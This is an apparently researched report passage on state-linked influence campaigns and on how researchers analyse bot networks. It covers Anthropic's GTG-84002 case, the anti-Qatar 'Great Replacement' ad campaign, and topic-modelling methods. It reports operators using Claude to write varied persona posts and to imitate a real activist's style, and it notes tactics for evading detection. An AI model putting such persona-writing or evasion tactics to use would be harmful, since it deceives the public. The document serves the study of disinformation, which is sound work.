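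It is unclear whether the two people gave the speeches. In its overview of influence cases, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony or dossiers reached their intended audiences. The Council's sessions are public, so anyone who knew the speakers' names could check, but Anthropic does not give them.

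Anthropic also rated the operation's impact using the Breakout Scale, developed by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It gave GTG-84002 a three because the activity ran across several platforms. The Malaysian operation also ran on several platforms, but Anthropic gave it a two because there was no sign that the material had reached real communities. Anthropic cites no such sign for GTG-84002 either, so the higher rating is not good evidence that many people saw the posts.

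### What an AI company can see

Twitter could see which accounts shared sign-in details, but it had to infer the operator's aim from the posts. Anthropic had that aim in writing, along with the names of the intended readers and drafts not yet posted.

Operators also tell chatbots things they would never post. In another case, Anthropic removed the accounts of three people who worked for Iranian propaganda institutions. They had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but then told Claude where they were, which institution they belonged to and what they did there.

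Anthropic can see much less after the operator copies the text and posts it elsewhere. In a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, it had the operator's prompts and scripts but could not identify all the channels that carried the output. A platform can count who saw a post but cannot see who asked a model to write it. An operator who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no conversations for any company to read.

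### The link to Emirati officials

Anthropic links GTG-84002 "with high confidence" to UAE government officials. Its published evidence is that the doctrine file named senior officials as the recipients of the work.

That is good evidence of whom the operator hoped to please, but weaker evidence of who gave the orders, since a contractor looking for business would also address documents to officials. The Istanbul firm behind the Malaysian operation was running a platform while it sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, and Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. Still, hundreds of sessions and 300 paid accounts would be a lot for a sales pitch. Anthropic may also have account or payment records, but it published only a summary and a few quoted phrases.

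Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking vigilant, but little to gain from accusing the UAE. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, calls Abu Dhabi, the emirate that dominates the UAE, a part-owner of the company. The UAE has denied supporting the RSF, but that denial doesn't address the fake accounts or the files.

### From hostages to the "Great Replacement"

The campaign against Qatar relied mainly on advertisements. Marc Owen Jones, who had counted the bots on the #bahrain and Qatar hashtags, tracked it for three years with the researcher Sohan Dsouza. *Manufacturing the Great Replacement* (Jones and Dsouza, 2026) dates the campaign's start to October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and took hostages to Gaza.

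The first advertisements in Europe concerned the hostages. They briefly targeted the president of the Red Cross before calling on Sheikha Moza, the mother of Qatar's emir, to use her influence to free the hostages. Qatar was mediating between Hamas and Israel at the time. The campaign then called for boycotts of Qatari investments such as Harrods and the football club Paris Saint-Germain.

By its later stages, the campaign's main claim was that Qatar was "Islamising" Europe. This is a version of the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that somebody is deliberately replacing white Europeans with immigrants, especially Muslims. Antisemitic versions blame Jewish financiers such as George Soros. Jones and Dsouza point out that the campaign blamed Qatar instead of Soros. The bots of 2017 had accused Qatar of helping Israel and "Jews", so the two campaigns could hardly have been aimed at the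 same audience.

In Lebanon the same operation attacked Iran and Hezbollah. It paid for billboards in the name of One Peace Global, an organisation that did not exist, and ran accounts with names such as "Shia Against the War". In 2026 it released AI-made videos that sarcastically thanked Iran "for destroying the South".

A British teenager complained on a forum about a "Save Europe. Stop Qatar" advertisement on a physics and maths revision website, according to Jones (2026) in *Revealed*. In November 2024, shortly before a state visit by Qatar's emir, Facebook advertisements compared him to Osama bin Laden and urged the Princess of Wales not to meet him.

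### Adding up 533 million exposures

Jones and Dsouza recorded 533 million "exposures" in 30 countries. They grade their key numbers in four tiers of confidence, and they keep what they recorded apart from a projection of 831 million, which allows for advertising they could not retrieve. The recorded total combines several kinds of count:

| What they counted | Items | Recorded audience | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
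| Advertising measured by Ad Clarity, a commercial tracker | 17 pages | 262 million | Impressions (times an advertisement appeared) |
| YouTube videos | 189 on 15 channels | 132 million | Views |
| Facebook advertisements | 1,473 | 94.7 million | Reach (accounts that saw an advertisement) |
| TikTok advertisements | 359 | 72.2 million | Reach |
| "No to the Iranian Occupation" on TikTok | 105 videos | 5.6 million | Views |

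These figures add up to 566.5 million, about 33 million more than the published total. Jones and Dsouza probably left some out to avoid double-counting Facebook advertisements that appear in both the tracker and Facebook's own archive.

The campaign had 154 million exposures in Britain, more than two for every resident. Someone who saw five different advertisements is counted five times. Jones and Dsouza describe the total as a composite, and it leaves out advertisements on ordinary websites, whose audience they could not measure. Jones compared the campaign with Russia's activity on Twitter in 2016, which drew 288 million impressions, but warned that platforms count audiences differently.

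Estimates of the cost have been less reliable. When the researchers first published on the campaign in July 2024, they estimated that its Facebook advertising had cost up to $270,000, a figure they considered conservative, according to Al-Monitor (2024). Meta then disclosed that the operator had spent $1.2 million, more than four times as much. Jones and Dsouza now estimate that the whole campaign cost $5 million to $11 million. The tracker's figures work out to about $6 per thousand impressions. At that rate, 831 million exposures would cost about $5 million, the bottom of their range.

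Meta's disclosure also supports their account of the first phase, as does its August 2024 threat report, which included the campaign (Byline Times, 2024). This support matters because Jones works at Northwestern University in Qatar, the country the campaign targeted. Nobody has confirmed the later phases in the same way, but the advertisements are in a public online archive.

### Sixty-four Facebook pages

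Meta removed the first network around the middle of May 2024. The advertising returned under new names in November 2024, and on a large scale in October 2025, this time on YouTube and TikTok as well as Facebook. In a Bluesky thread, Jones (2026) counts 72 named campaigns on 64 Facebook page identities, with names such as "Qatarsis", "Doha Dirt" and "The Rotten Emir". Each had its own branding, as though dozens of small groups were independently campaigning against Qatar.

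The May 2024 removal may not have been complete either. In a second thread, about advertising around elections, Jones (2026) reports that advertisements from one of the French pages, Défendons la laïcité ("Let's defend secularism"), reached 3.7 million people in France on 13 June.

The operator bought the advertisements through intermediaries in Vietnam, Brazil and Belgium. When the researchers contacted them, a man in Vietnam said he had sold his services to somebody on Telegram. A Brazilian agency that was closing down said it had sold its Google advertising accounts to a person on Facebook who had since deleted their profile. Vietnam has a black market in hacked Facebook accounts used to run advertisements, and Jones told AFP that the country was "simply a proxy".

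The campaign continued after the report came out. Dysinfluence's *Media Timeline*, part of the researchers' archive, lists 1,135 images and videos, the latest from 5 November 2026, a week after publication.

### Advertising before elections

Jones argues that the advertising became more intense before European elections. The evidence differs a good deal from one country to another.

In France, 84 advertisements started running between July and late September 2026, before an election for half the Senate on 27 September. They drew 37 million exposures, or about 12 million a month. Exposures rose to 18 million in October, after the vote. Local officials, mostly municipal councillors, elect French senators, and few of the people who saw the advertisements can have had a vote. The presidential election of 2027 would be a more plausible target.

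The German case is stronger. A run of advertisements began at the end of June 2026 and continued until 6 September, the day of a state election in Saxony-Anhalt. It accounted for 26.6 million of the 40.2 million exposures recorded in Germany that year. The next batch on TikTok was smaller and began on 22 September. But the videos that Jones lists were about Berlin rather than Saxony-Anhalt, and his figures cover all of Germany.

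In Italy the dated advertisements ended four weeks before local elections in May 2026, and most were about Iran. In Britain the first wave of buying stopped on 17 May 2024, before the general election in July and more than two months before the anti-Muslim riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport. The advertisements may have hardened attitudes by then, but their timing doesn't connect them to the riots. Jones thinks the campaign mainly aimed to change attitudes over years.

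### Hebrew folder names and an unknown client

The campaign's production files give a better clue to its origin than its advertising accounts do. According to *Covert campaign traced to Israel pushed the far right's "Great Replacement" myth* (2026), a summary of the study by the activist site YAC News, production files from the campaign's channels had Hebrew drive and folder names, dates that fit a Sunday-to-Thursday working week, and times that fit daytime in Israel.

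The Hebrew names are the main evidence of a link to Israel, because Saudi Arabia also works from Sunday to Thursday and its clocks match Israel's in summer. The UAE's government has worked from Monday to Friday since 2022, so the files do not look like the work of an Emirati office.

The campaign also appeared to use at least 24 sockpuppet accounts to edit Wikipedia articles, including passages about Qatar's influence abroad. One editing session exposed an Israeli internet address, probably because the operator mixed up two accounts. The address could belong to a VPN, which operators usually use to hide their location, but an Israeli address would be a strange choice for someone trying to look unconnected with Israel.

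In 2024 Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical public relations executive who later chaired the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, promoted some of the campaign's material. He might have known who was behind it, or he might simply have agreed with it and passed it on.

Together these clues make it likely that people in Israel produced at least part of the campaign, but Jones and Dsouza say that the ultimate client remains unknown. An Israeli company could have worked for the Israeli government, a political group, a rich individual or a foreign client. In his thread on elections, Jones goes further and blames "Israel-backed entities", but the study's more cautious wording is easier to defend. Jones and Dsouza also note that, at around the time the advertisements about Sheikha Moza appeared, Israeli influence specialists were planning a campaign to smear Qatar to put pressure on Hamas. That makes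 a link more plausible, but several groups had the same aim that autumn.

At least one other anti-Qatar operation was active in those years. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) mentions a network, exposed by OpenAI, in which one cluster of accounts presented Qatar's investments in the United States as a threat to the American way of life. DFRLab treats this network as separate from the campaign that Jones and Dsouza found.

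### Buying an audience instead of faking a crowd

The bots of 2017 depended on the trending list to reach people. Advertisers can reach millions without it, even from a page with no followers, because the platform shows their ads to people in whichever country they pick.

The Russian seller that DFRLab found charged about a third as much for a thousand reposts as the campaign seems to have paid for a thousand impressions. Unlike an impression, though, a bot's repost may never appear on anyone's screen.

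Jones's creation-date test looks for a spike in new accounts, and 64 Facebook pages opened over three years would not produce one. But Facebook keeps a public library of advertisements, with figures for their reach, so Jones and Dsouza could estimate the size of the audience, which nobody could do for the bots of 2017. The operator had ways to avoid this scrutiny, such as paying through a changing set of companies and keeping the advertisements from being classed as political. Some French advertisements spelled the country's name "Q@tar", presumably to get past automated checks.

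Viewers can see that somebody has paid for an advertisement, so it is less effective than a crowd for faking agreement. This may be why the campaign also used tactics that looked spontaneous. It published a petition, signed by more than 7,500 people, in the name of an invented human rights group, and staged a protest outside a Valentino shop in Atlanta. The invented brands partly served the same purpose.

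Repost bots can only repeat a message, and Jones found the #bahrain network through this repetition. A language model can write a different post for each fake persona, so a search for identical text would not find the posts. Anthropic describes an operator in Kenya who ordered political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people.

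Personas can also hold conversations, which used to require a human operator. In another of Anthropic's cases, people linked to the MEK, the exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. Claude then wrote to his contacts in his style, and Anthropic believes they did not know the account was AI-assisted. A separate operator, apparently working for an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, had Claude write posts for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. The operator had prepared more than 255 fake accounts, which Anthropic thinks had not yet been used.

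GTG-84002 is a less clear example of personas replacing bots. It had 300 accounts, far fewer than the 2,831 bots that Jones counted on a single hashtag in June 2017, and much of Claude's work went into documents for small, influential audiences, which reposting could not have produced. But its social media posts were more like those of older bot networks. On 4 June the accounts on #SudanIslamists shared almost the same picture, which anyone sorting the hashtag's posts in a spreadsheet, as Jones did in 2016, would probably have noticed.

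## How researchers work out what a network talks about

Anthropic could read the aims of the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood in the operator's instructions, but most researchers have only the posts. They choose which posts to collect, separate the network's posts from everyone else's, clean the text, sort it into topics, and compare the result with what ordinary users post about. A choice at any of these steps can change which topic ranks first.

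### Hashtags, keywords and accounts

Collecting posts by hashtag is the easiest method, but the choice of hashtags determines much of what researchers find. The hostile hashtags that Jones picked show which accusations the bots made against Qatar, but not whether the same accounts posted about Yemen or football the rest of the week. Abrahams and Leber treated each hashtag as a conversation about one topic, which is reasonable for most hashtags but not for flooded ones, where many of the posts are about something else.

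Keyword searches also find people who use no hashtag, but they bring in unrelated posts. Abokhodair and colleagues searched for Syria and five of its cities, including Hama. The letters "hama" also appear in many Japanese posts, which is one reason they discarded 207 posts from their English sample, compared with 11 from their sample of ordinary Arabic users.

Researchers who use Twitter's archives start from accounts. This is the only way to see everything a network posted, including its prayers and advertisements, but somebody has to identify the network first.

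A compromise is to collect everything from a few sources and filter it later. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, downloaded every message that six Telegram channels published over chosen periods, then kept those that contained a keyword on subjects such as the war in Gaza. The keywords still determine what they analyse, but they could check the excluded messages for anything the filter missed. On Reddit they had to search by keyword from the start, and the search returned nothing for four of their six subjects.

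Researchers also have to remove the search word from the results. *#FailedRevolutions* (2015), a study of the origins of support for the Islamic State, looked for the hashtags that best distinguished groups of users. The researchers ignored posts that mentioned the Islamic State, because its name would otherwise have topped the list without being informative.

### Where the network ends

The way researchers identify bots also affects the topics they find. If they look for accounts that post identical text, they will find networks with few topics and miss those that cover many subjects in different words.

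Results can also depend on where researchers draw the line between bots and people. In *Echoes of Automation*, Bal and Pacheco (2025) studied more than 315 million posts about Brazilian politics, using a program that scores accounts from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble bots. They tried cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.9, the share of replies among the bots' posts rose from about 25% to nearly 80% after the 2018 presidential election, a much sharper change than at the lower cut-offs. They looked for topics only at 0.5, so it is unclear whether a higher cut-off would have changed the topics too.

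### Cleaning Arabic and Persian text

A computer treats two spellings of a word as two different words. The Arabic name for Iran, for example, formally begins with a letter with a small mark, the hamza, beneath it, but many people leave the mark out. Fawzi and colleagues therefore searched for Iran, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and President Sisi in two spellings each.

Persian text causes a similar problem because Persian and Arabic keyboards produce different codes for the letters *kaf* and *ya*. The letters look much the same on screen, but a search typed on one keyboard can miss posts typed on the other. Persian writers are also supposed to put an invisible character between some prefixes and the rest of the word, but many type a space or nothing at all, so the same verb can appear in three forms.

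Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2019), in *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?*, describe a typical way to clean Arabic posts. They removed vowel marks, links, punctuation, numbers, two-letter words, repeated letters (as in "thaaanks"), the decorative stroke that stretches a word, and very common words such as prepositions. They then kept the 10,000 most frequent words among those used by at least ten accounts but no more than half of all accounts.

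Arabic also writes "and", "to" and "the" as part of the next word, so "and to the Houthis" is a single word. Software can cut such a word down to its stem or replace it with its dictionary form. Albadi and colleagues tried both and got their best results without either, although they were measuring how well they could detect bots, not how clear the topics were.

Dialects are harder to analyse because the same word can mean different things in two countries, and most language software is built for Modern Standard Arabic. The accounts in the network that Jones studied in May 2017 wrote in that formal language, while ordinary users mostly write in dialect. Software would probably have made more mistakes with the ordinary users' posts, and those errors alone could make the network's topics look clearer than theirs.

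Researchers also need to decide what to do with hashtags, which in Arabic usually join several words with underscores. If a program keeps "Qatar_is_the_bankroller_of_terror" whole, it counts one long word and no mention of Qatar. If it splits the hashtag, it counts every post that carries it as being about Qatar and terrorism, even if the rest of the post is a football score. Bal and Pacheco deleted hashtags, but that would leave no text to analyze in a post that consisted of a hashtag and a picture.

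### The same 1,000 posts, counted two ways

In the invented campaign praising a higher petrol price, a researcher collects 1,000 posts from the network's accounts. Five original posts praise the price rise, and the network has reposted each of them 115 times. The accounts have also written 200 different prayers, with 100 reposts between them, and 80 posts about football, with 40 reposts.

| Topic | Original posts | Reposts | Share of all 1,000 posts | Share of the 285 original posts |
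|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol price | 5 | 575 | 58% | 2% |
| Prayers | 200 | 100 | 30% | 70% |
| Football | 80 | 40 | 12% | 28% |

Petrol is the most common topic by a wide margin if the researcher counts every repost, but the least common if they count each post once. Both counts are correct. Counting reposts shows what the operator was trying to push, which is usually what people want to know about a political network. Counting each post once is better for judging how the accounts tried to pass as ordinary users, because it shows what they wrote.

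Removing reposts still leaves copies that accounts published as new posts. The accounts that Jones found on #bahrain in 2016 published four texts this way, so a program that removed reposts would have kept all 5,556 posts, while one that removed duplicates would have kept four.

Abokhodair and colleagues left reposts out of their samples, although reposts made up nearly half of a typical core bot's activity. This probably made little difference in their case, because the 181 posts that the network pushed into the weekly top 100 had roughly the same mix of news, opinion and unrelated subjects as its original posts. The bots seem to have reposted whatever was available.

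### Counting hashtags

Researchers often begin by listing the hashtags a network used most. Everyday hashtags tend to fill this list, so Darwish and colleagues also measured how much each hashtag's use varied from day to day. If people use a morning greeting hashtag 1,000 times every day for a week, and a political hashtag 7,000 times on Monday and not at all on the other six days, both have the same total, but the standard deviation is 0 for the greeting and about 2,450 for the political hashtag. Darwish and colleagues gave the highest scores to hashtags with both a large total and a large variation, the pattern a campaign should produce.

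Only three of the 15 highest-scoring hashtags among promoters of Egypt's President Sisi concerned Egypt, while seven concerned the UAE. Among his opponents, 14 of the 15 concerned Egypt. Far fewer pro-Sisi accounts were from the UAE than from Egypt, but the Emirati ones posted five times as much.

However, a hashtag shows only where the author wanted a post to appear. The Syrian botnet tagged its story about the BBC and Jimmy Savile #Syria, so a count of hashtags would have recorded it as a post about Syria.

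### Thematic coding and Krippendorff's alpha

In thematic coding, people read the posts and assign each one to a category. Written rules settle the difficult cases. For example, when a post began with another user's name, Abokhodair and colleagues' coders had to ignore the name and could call the post "conversation" only if the rest fitted no other category. A video of a battle counted as first-hand testimony, or as news if it had a military unit's logo on it.

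Fawzi and colleagues read the posts before writing their categories. They gave each post a provisional code, then merged the codes that overlapped. This makes it easier to notice an unexpected topic, but the categories depend more on one reader's judgement.

To check that the categories mean the same thing to different people, two or more coders label the same posts. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

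α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement that would result from dealing out the same labels at random. With two coders and categories that have no order, Dₒ is the share of posts on which the two differ. Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn from the combined pile are different:

Dₑ = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the total number of labels, n꜀ is the number of labels in one category, and Σ means adding up over all categories.

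Suppose two coders sort 100 posts into "war in Yemen" and "something else". They both choose Yemen for 10 posts, both choose something else for 80, and disagree about the other 10, so they agree on 90% of the posts. Of their 200 labels, 30 are "war in Yemen" and 170 are "something else", so Dₑ is 1 − (30 × 29 + 170 × 169) ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.256. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.256, or about 0.61. Alpha is lower than the 90% agreement because most posts were not about Yemen, so the coders would have agreed on many of them by chance.

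Krippendorff recommends a score of at least 0.8 on alpha, his measure of agreement between coders, and regards 0.667 as the lowest value that can support tentative conclusions. Most studies of the region's networks use Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement but works only for two coders who label every post. Alpha can also handle more coders, missing labels and ordered scales. With two coders and a hundred or more posts, the two measures usually give almost the same number. By Krippendorff's standard, Fawzi and colleagues' 0.91 is very good, while Abokhodair and colleagues' 0.64 is just below the minimum. Abokhodair and colleagues' coders agreed fairly well on news (0.74) and spam (0.75) but poorly on opinion (0.50).

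Agreement tends to fall as the task becomes more detailed. *ProBel* (2026) draws on texts in which readers marked the exact words that used any of 23 propaganda techniques. Individual readers' agreement with the final labels was 0.546 in Arabic and 0.535 in English on gamma, a measure that also considers where each marked passage begins and ends. The similar scores suggest the difficulty comes from the task rather than from Arabic.

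### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Reading 1,000 posts takes days, and some of Twitter's archives contain tens of millions. Topic models group texts automatically, without predefined categories. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003.

LDA assumes that word order does not matter. It also assumes that there is a fixed number of topics, that each topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and that every document is a mixture of the topics. Imagine a writer who picks a topic from the document's mixture, picks a word from that topic, and repeats this until the document is finished. The chance of finding a given word in a document is then:

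P(word in document) = Σ P(topic in document) × P(word in topic)

For example, an account's posts might be 70% prayers and 30% the war in Yemen. If "Houthi" makes up 5% of the words in the Yemen topic and 0.01% of those in the prayer topic, it should make up 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.01%, or about 1.5%, of the account's words. The software starts with only the words and looks for the topics and mixtures that best explain them. "Dirichlet" refers to the probability distribution that the model assumes the mixtures follow.

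LDA produces a list of probable words for each topic and the share of each topic in each document. Researchers have to name the topics and choose how many there should be. Bal and Pacheco tried between 5 and 30 topics for their Brazilian posts and kept 20 because those were the easiest to interpret. They then used ChatGPT to help connect the word lists with Brazilian politics. The candidate Jair Bolsonaro came up repeatedly in the bots' topics, while people discussed more candidates and issues. But Bal and Pacheco trained separate models on the bots' and people's posts, so the two sets of topics don't match, and they had to compare them by eye.

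Short posts are a problem for LDA because ten words give little evidence of a post's mix of topics. Albadi and colleagues avoided this by treating up to 200 posts from each account as one document. They used a single model for bots and people, so they could compare each topic's share in the two groups directly.

### Bots and religious hatred in 2017

Albadi and colleagues built one of the first bot detectors designed for Arabic. They began with 6,000 Arabic posts from November 2017, each mentioning one of six religious groups in neutral terms. Crowd workers had judged 42% of the posts hateful, most often when a post mentioned Jews, atheists or Shia. The team kept the 1,750 active accounts that had written more hateful posts than non-hateful ones in this collection, and downloaded up to 3,200 recent posts from each.

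Two team members, both native Arabic speakers, scored 450 of the accounts from 0 (very unlikely to be a bot) to 5 (very likely), spending about 15 minutes on each. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the accounts and tested it on the rest. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the accounts in the same order. The correlation was 0.43 for Botometer, which does not analyse Arabic text and often gave high scores to people who had posted little.

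The detector's most useful signal was that bots seldom replied to anyone. But the team's labelling criteria counted never replying as bot-like, so the detector had partly learned the labellers' own rules.

The researchers applied the detector to the accounts they had not scored by hand, and judged that 185 of 1,747 accounts were probably bots. These accounts had written 238 of the 2,212 hateful posts, or about 11%.

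The true share may well be higher. Among the 450 accounts scored by hand, 77 (17%) were probably bots, but the detector found at most 108 among the other 1,297 (8%). The 450 were a representative sample, so the two figures should be similar. The detector probably missed some bots, because models like this tend to pull extreme scores towards the average. The bots scored by hand wrote 109 of 555 hateful posts, or about 20%, though the paper gives 22.6%. The researchers also excluded 543 accounts that Twitter had already suspended, which probably included more bots than average. Even so, people seem to have written most of the hateful posts the team studied.

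By March 2019 Twitter had suspended only 11% of the bots that the team identified. This is another reason to doubt estimates of bot numbers that rely on suspensions, such as one by Abrahams and Leber.

The researchers used an LDA model with seven topics to identify the main topic of each of the 450 accounts. They read the word list for each topic and named the topics sport, videos, books, Islamic prayers, the Houthis, Jews and Jerusalem. About 44% of the bots posted mainly prayers, compared with 21% of the human accounts. The bots also covered fewer topics, but this was partly because the labellers had counted a focus on one subject as a sign of a bot.

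Albadi and colleagues say that the bots took part in disputes about Israel, Palestine and Yemen, but the people in the sample discussed these topics about as much. Both groups were in the sample because of hateful posts, many of them about Jews or Shia. Hostility to Jews often appears alongside hostility to Israel, and the Houthis in Yemen belong to a branch of Shia Islam. A sample built from insults to football fans would have produced different topics.

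The news at the time may also have influenced the topics. In December 2017, Houthi fighters killed Yemen's former president Ali Abdullah Saleh, and President Trump recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital. "Jerusalem", "Houthi", "Saleh" and "death" are all prominent in the topics. The topic that the researchers named after Jews includes "Saleh" and "death", which suggests that it mixed two subjects and that its name describes only one of them.

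### Clustering sentence embeddings

LDA does not connect "Houthis" with "Ansar Allah", the movement's own name, unless the same accounts use both. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) starts instead from sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a language model produces for each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The software, also called BERTopic, first reduces each embedding to a few numbers, because distances between texts tell us little when there are hundreds. It then looks for areas where many posts lie close together and makes each one a cluster. Posts that are not close to any cluster become outliers. Finally, it treats all the posts in a cluster as one long document and gives each word a score, using a formula called class-based TF-IDF:

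W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A ÷ f(t))

Here tf(t, c) is the number of times word t appears in cluster c, f(t) is the number of times it appears across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. A word scores highly if it is common in one cluster and rare elsewhere.

Suppose the clusters average 10,000 words. In the Yemen cluster, "God" appears 400 times and "Houthi" 300 times, but across all the clusters "God" appears 6,000 times and "Houthi" only 320. With natural logarithms, "God" scores 400 × log(1 + 10,000 ÷ 6,000), or about 392, and "Houthi" scores 300 × log(1 + 10,000 ÷ 320), or about 1,042. The formula correctly ranks "Houthi" as the better description of the cluster.

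Grootendorst tested BERTopic on 44,253 of Donald Trump's tweets, and its topics were more coherent than those of LDA and three other kinds of model. Coherence measures how often a topic's main words appear together, on a scale from −1 to 1. BERTopic scored 0.066, so its topics were still fairly loose. Grootendorst warns that such scores are only a rough guide to what readers find useful.

BERTopic assigns each post to a single topic, so a post that praises the Saudi king and attacks Qatar can be counted under only one of the two. Researchers still influence the number of topics. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026), which sorted academic papers, the software produced 115 topics, and the researchers merged them into 30 and then 20. *Spatiotemporal Change-Points in Development Discourse* (2026) compared 18 versions and kept one with 103 topics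 and a minimum of 115 posts per cluster. With that minimum, a network's 60 posts about a port in Somalia could not form their own topic.

Bot networks also complicate topic modelling, because hundreds of copies of one text have the same embedding and form a tight cluster. If researchers had run BERTopic on the 2016 #bahrain tweets, it might have returned each of the four repeated texts as a separate topic.

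For Arabic, the choice of language model for the embeddings matters because many models were trained on little dialect. *Audience Engagement with Arabic Women's Social Empowerment and Wellbeing* (2026) therefore replaced the embeddings with weighted counts of the 4,000 most frequent words and word pairs, and kept the rest of the method. This loses some of the benefit of embeddings, since the method again treats "Houthis" and "Ansar Allah" as unrelated.

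### Labelling by language models

Researchers can also give a chatbot the written categories and have it label each post. This is much cheaper than employing readers, and the chatbot can generate an explanation for each label.

In *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026), two native speakers labelled 200 Arabic posts as positive or negative and agreed on 192. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched their labels on 83.9% of those 192 posts (kappa 0.63), and Qwen3, a Chinese model, matched them on 66.3% (kappa 0.33). The test excluded the eight posts on which the two people disagreed, so the models had a slightly easier task.

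*AraHopeCorpus* (2026), a collection of Arabic comments on the war in Gaza, cites earlier findings that ChatGPT was quick but had trouble with subtle categories and less common dialects. Sarcasm and coded insults, such as calling Al Jazeera "the channel of pigs", would probably also be difficult. Current AI models have improved a good deal since GPT-4.1 and would probably do better, but researchers would still need to check them on posts from the network they are studying.

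Labeling errors matter most for rare topics. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are about Yemen, and a model labels 84% of posts correctly whether they are about Yemen or not. It will find 420 of the 500, but it will also wrongly label 1,520 of the other 9,500 as about Yemen. The researcher would conclude that 19% of the posts concern Yemen, when the true figure is 5%. Having people label a random sample would let the researcher detect and correct the error.

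A safer way to use a language model is to have people choose the labels and the model explain them. *ProBel* did this with GPT-o1, following a method from 2025.

### Ordinary users as a baseline

To interpret a botnet's topics, researchers need to compare them with what other people were posting about. War news was the Syrian botnet's largest category, but it was only 1.5 times as common there as among ordinary Arabic users, while posts unrelated to the war were 11 times as common. Abokhodair and colleagues therefore emphasised diversion.

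Twitter's archives of state-linked accounts include no ordinary accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) adds control accounts that posted about similar topics in the same years. For the Emirati archive, it pairs 3,658 state-linked accounts with 10,545 controls. The state-linked accounts published about 3.5 times as many posts, but the two groups used almost the same number of different hashtags, about 93,000 and 94,000. This suggests that the state-linked accounts repeated themselves more, although the control group would use more different hashtags in any case because it is larger.

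Contrary to a common assumption, a high share of reposts would not have exposed the Emirati network, because reposts made up 49% of the state-linked accounts' posts and 61% of the controls'. The controls are less useful for comparing topics because the researchers chose accounts with similar interests.

### Filler posts

Many networks publish far more prayers, sport and advertising than politics, so a topic model run on all their posts may return no political topics. If 1% of a network's posts are about Iran and the researcher asks for ten topics, the software will probably spread those posts among topics on other subjects.

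Researchers can remove the filler before looking for topics, but they then have to decide which posts are political. Fawzi and colleagues identified political posts using a list of names that included Qatar, Libya and the Houthis, but not Israel, Palestine or Somalia. The Egyptian archive contains more than 20,000 posts about Somalia, and this method would have excluded any that quoted scripture without also naming something on the list.

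It is safer to remove only known filler, such as posts sent by prayer apps. This leaves more to read but does not depend on guessing the topics. Researchers should still report how much filler they removed, because a network that posts mostly advertisements may belong to a marketing company rather than a ministry.

### Topics and narratives

A topic is a subject, while a narrative makes a claim about it. A topic model could return the words "Qatar", "Iran" and "terrorism" from posts accusing Qatar of funding Iranian terrorism, posts from Qataris denying it, or a mixture of the two. Jones's categories for the bots' posts, such as "Qatar supports Iran", were narratives, and he could find them only because he read about 1,000 posts. Fawzi and colleagues found Saudi and Iranian accounts quoting the same verse against each other's side, so identical texts can support opposite narratives.

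Antonakaki and Ioannidis looked for signs that several sources were spreading a narrative together by combining four measures: how varied the vocabulary was, how much posting came in bursts, how many phrases the sources shared, and how similar the messages were in meaning. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian Telegram channel, ranked first in four of the six subjects. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, ranked last in all six, although its messages were very similar in meaning. It wrote in Russian, so its vocabulary looked more varied and it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels.

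The same would probably happen to a Gulf network that published in two languages. The identical posts about Isa Qasim in 2016 appeared in both Arabic and English, and a measure based on shared phrases would treat the Arabic posts as unrelated to the English ones. The score also does not identify what the messages are meant to make people believe, so somebody still has to read them.

### The topics found in each case

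Researchers identified most of the topics in the case studies by reading the posts, often after choosing a hashtag that already named the subject. Only the study of religious hatred used a topic model.

| Case | How researchers found the topics | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| #Syria, 2011 | Read the posts of seven accounts | Football results, photographs, sitcoms, armed gangs |
| Syrian botnet, 2012 | Coded 1,022 original posts and compared them with ordinary users' | War news from the government's side, foreign news, harmless domestic news |
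| #bahrain, 2016 | Counted identical texts, then read them | Shia "terrorism", Iran, praise for Saudi Arabia |
| Promoters of Egypt's president, before mid-2017 | Scored hashtags by volume and variation | The UAE, Egypt |
| Accounts spreading religious hatred, 2017 | LDA with seven topics | Prayers, the Houthis, Jews, Jerusalem, sport |
| Qatar crisis, 2017 | Chose hostile hashtags, then coded about 1,000 posts | Terrorism, Israel, the Muslim Brotherhood, Iran |
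| Saudi women's rights activists, 2018 | Treated each hashtag as a topic and read the leading posts | The arrests, accusations of spying |
| 279 regional hashtags, 2019–20 | Regional experts chose the hashtags | Turkey's invasion of Syria, the killing of Soleimani, mass protests |
| Smaat's Saudi accounts | Examined posts, hashtags and posting apps | Prayers, sport, advertising, Qatar, Khashoggi |
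| El Fagr's Egyptian accounts | Counted posts, links and hashtags | Prayers, Iran, Somalia |
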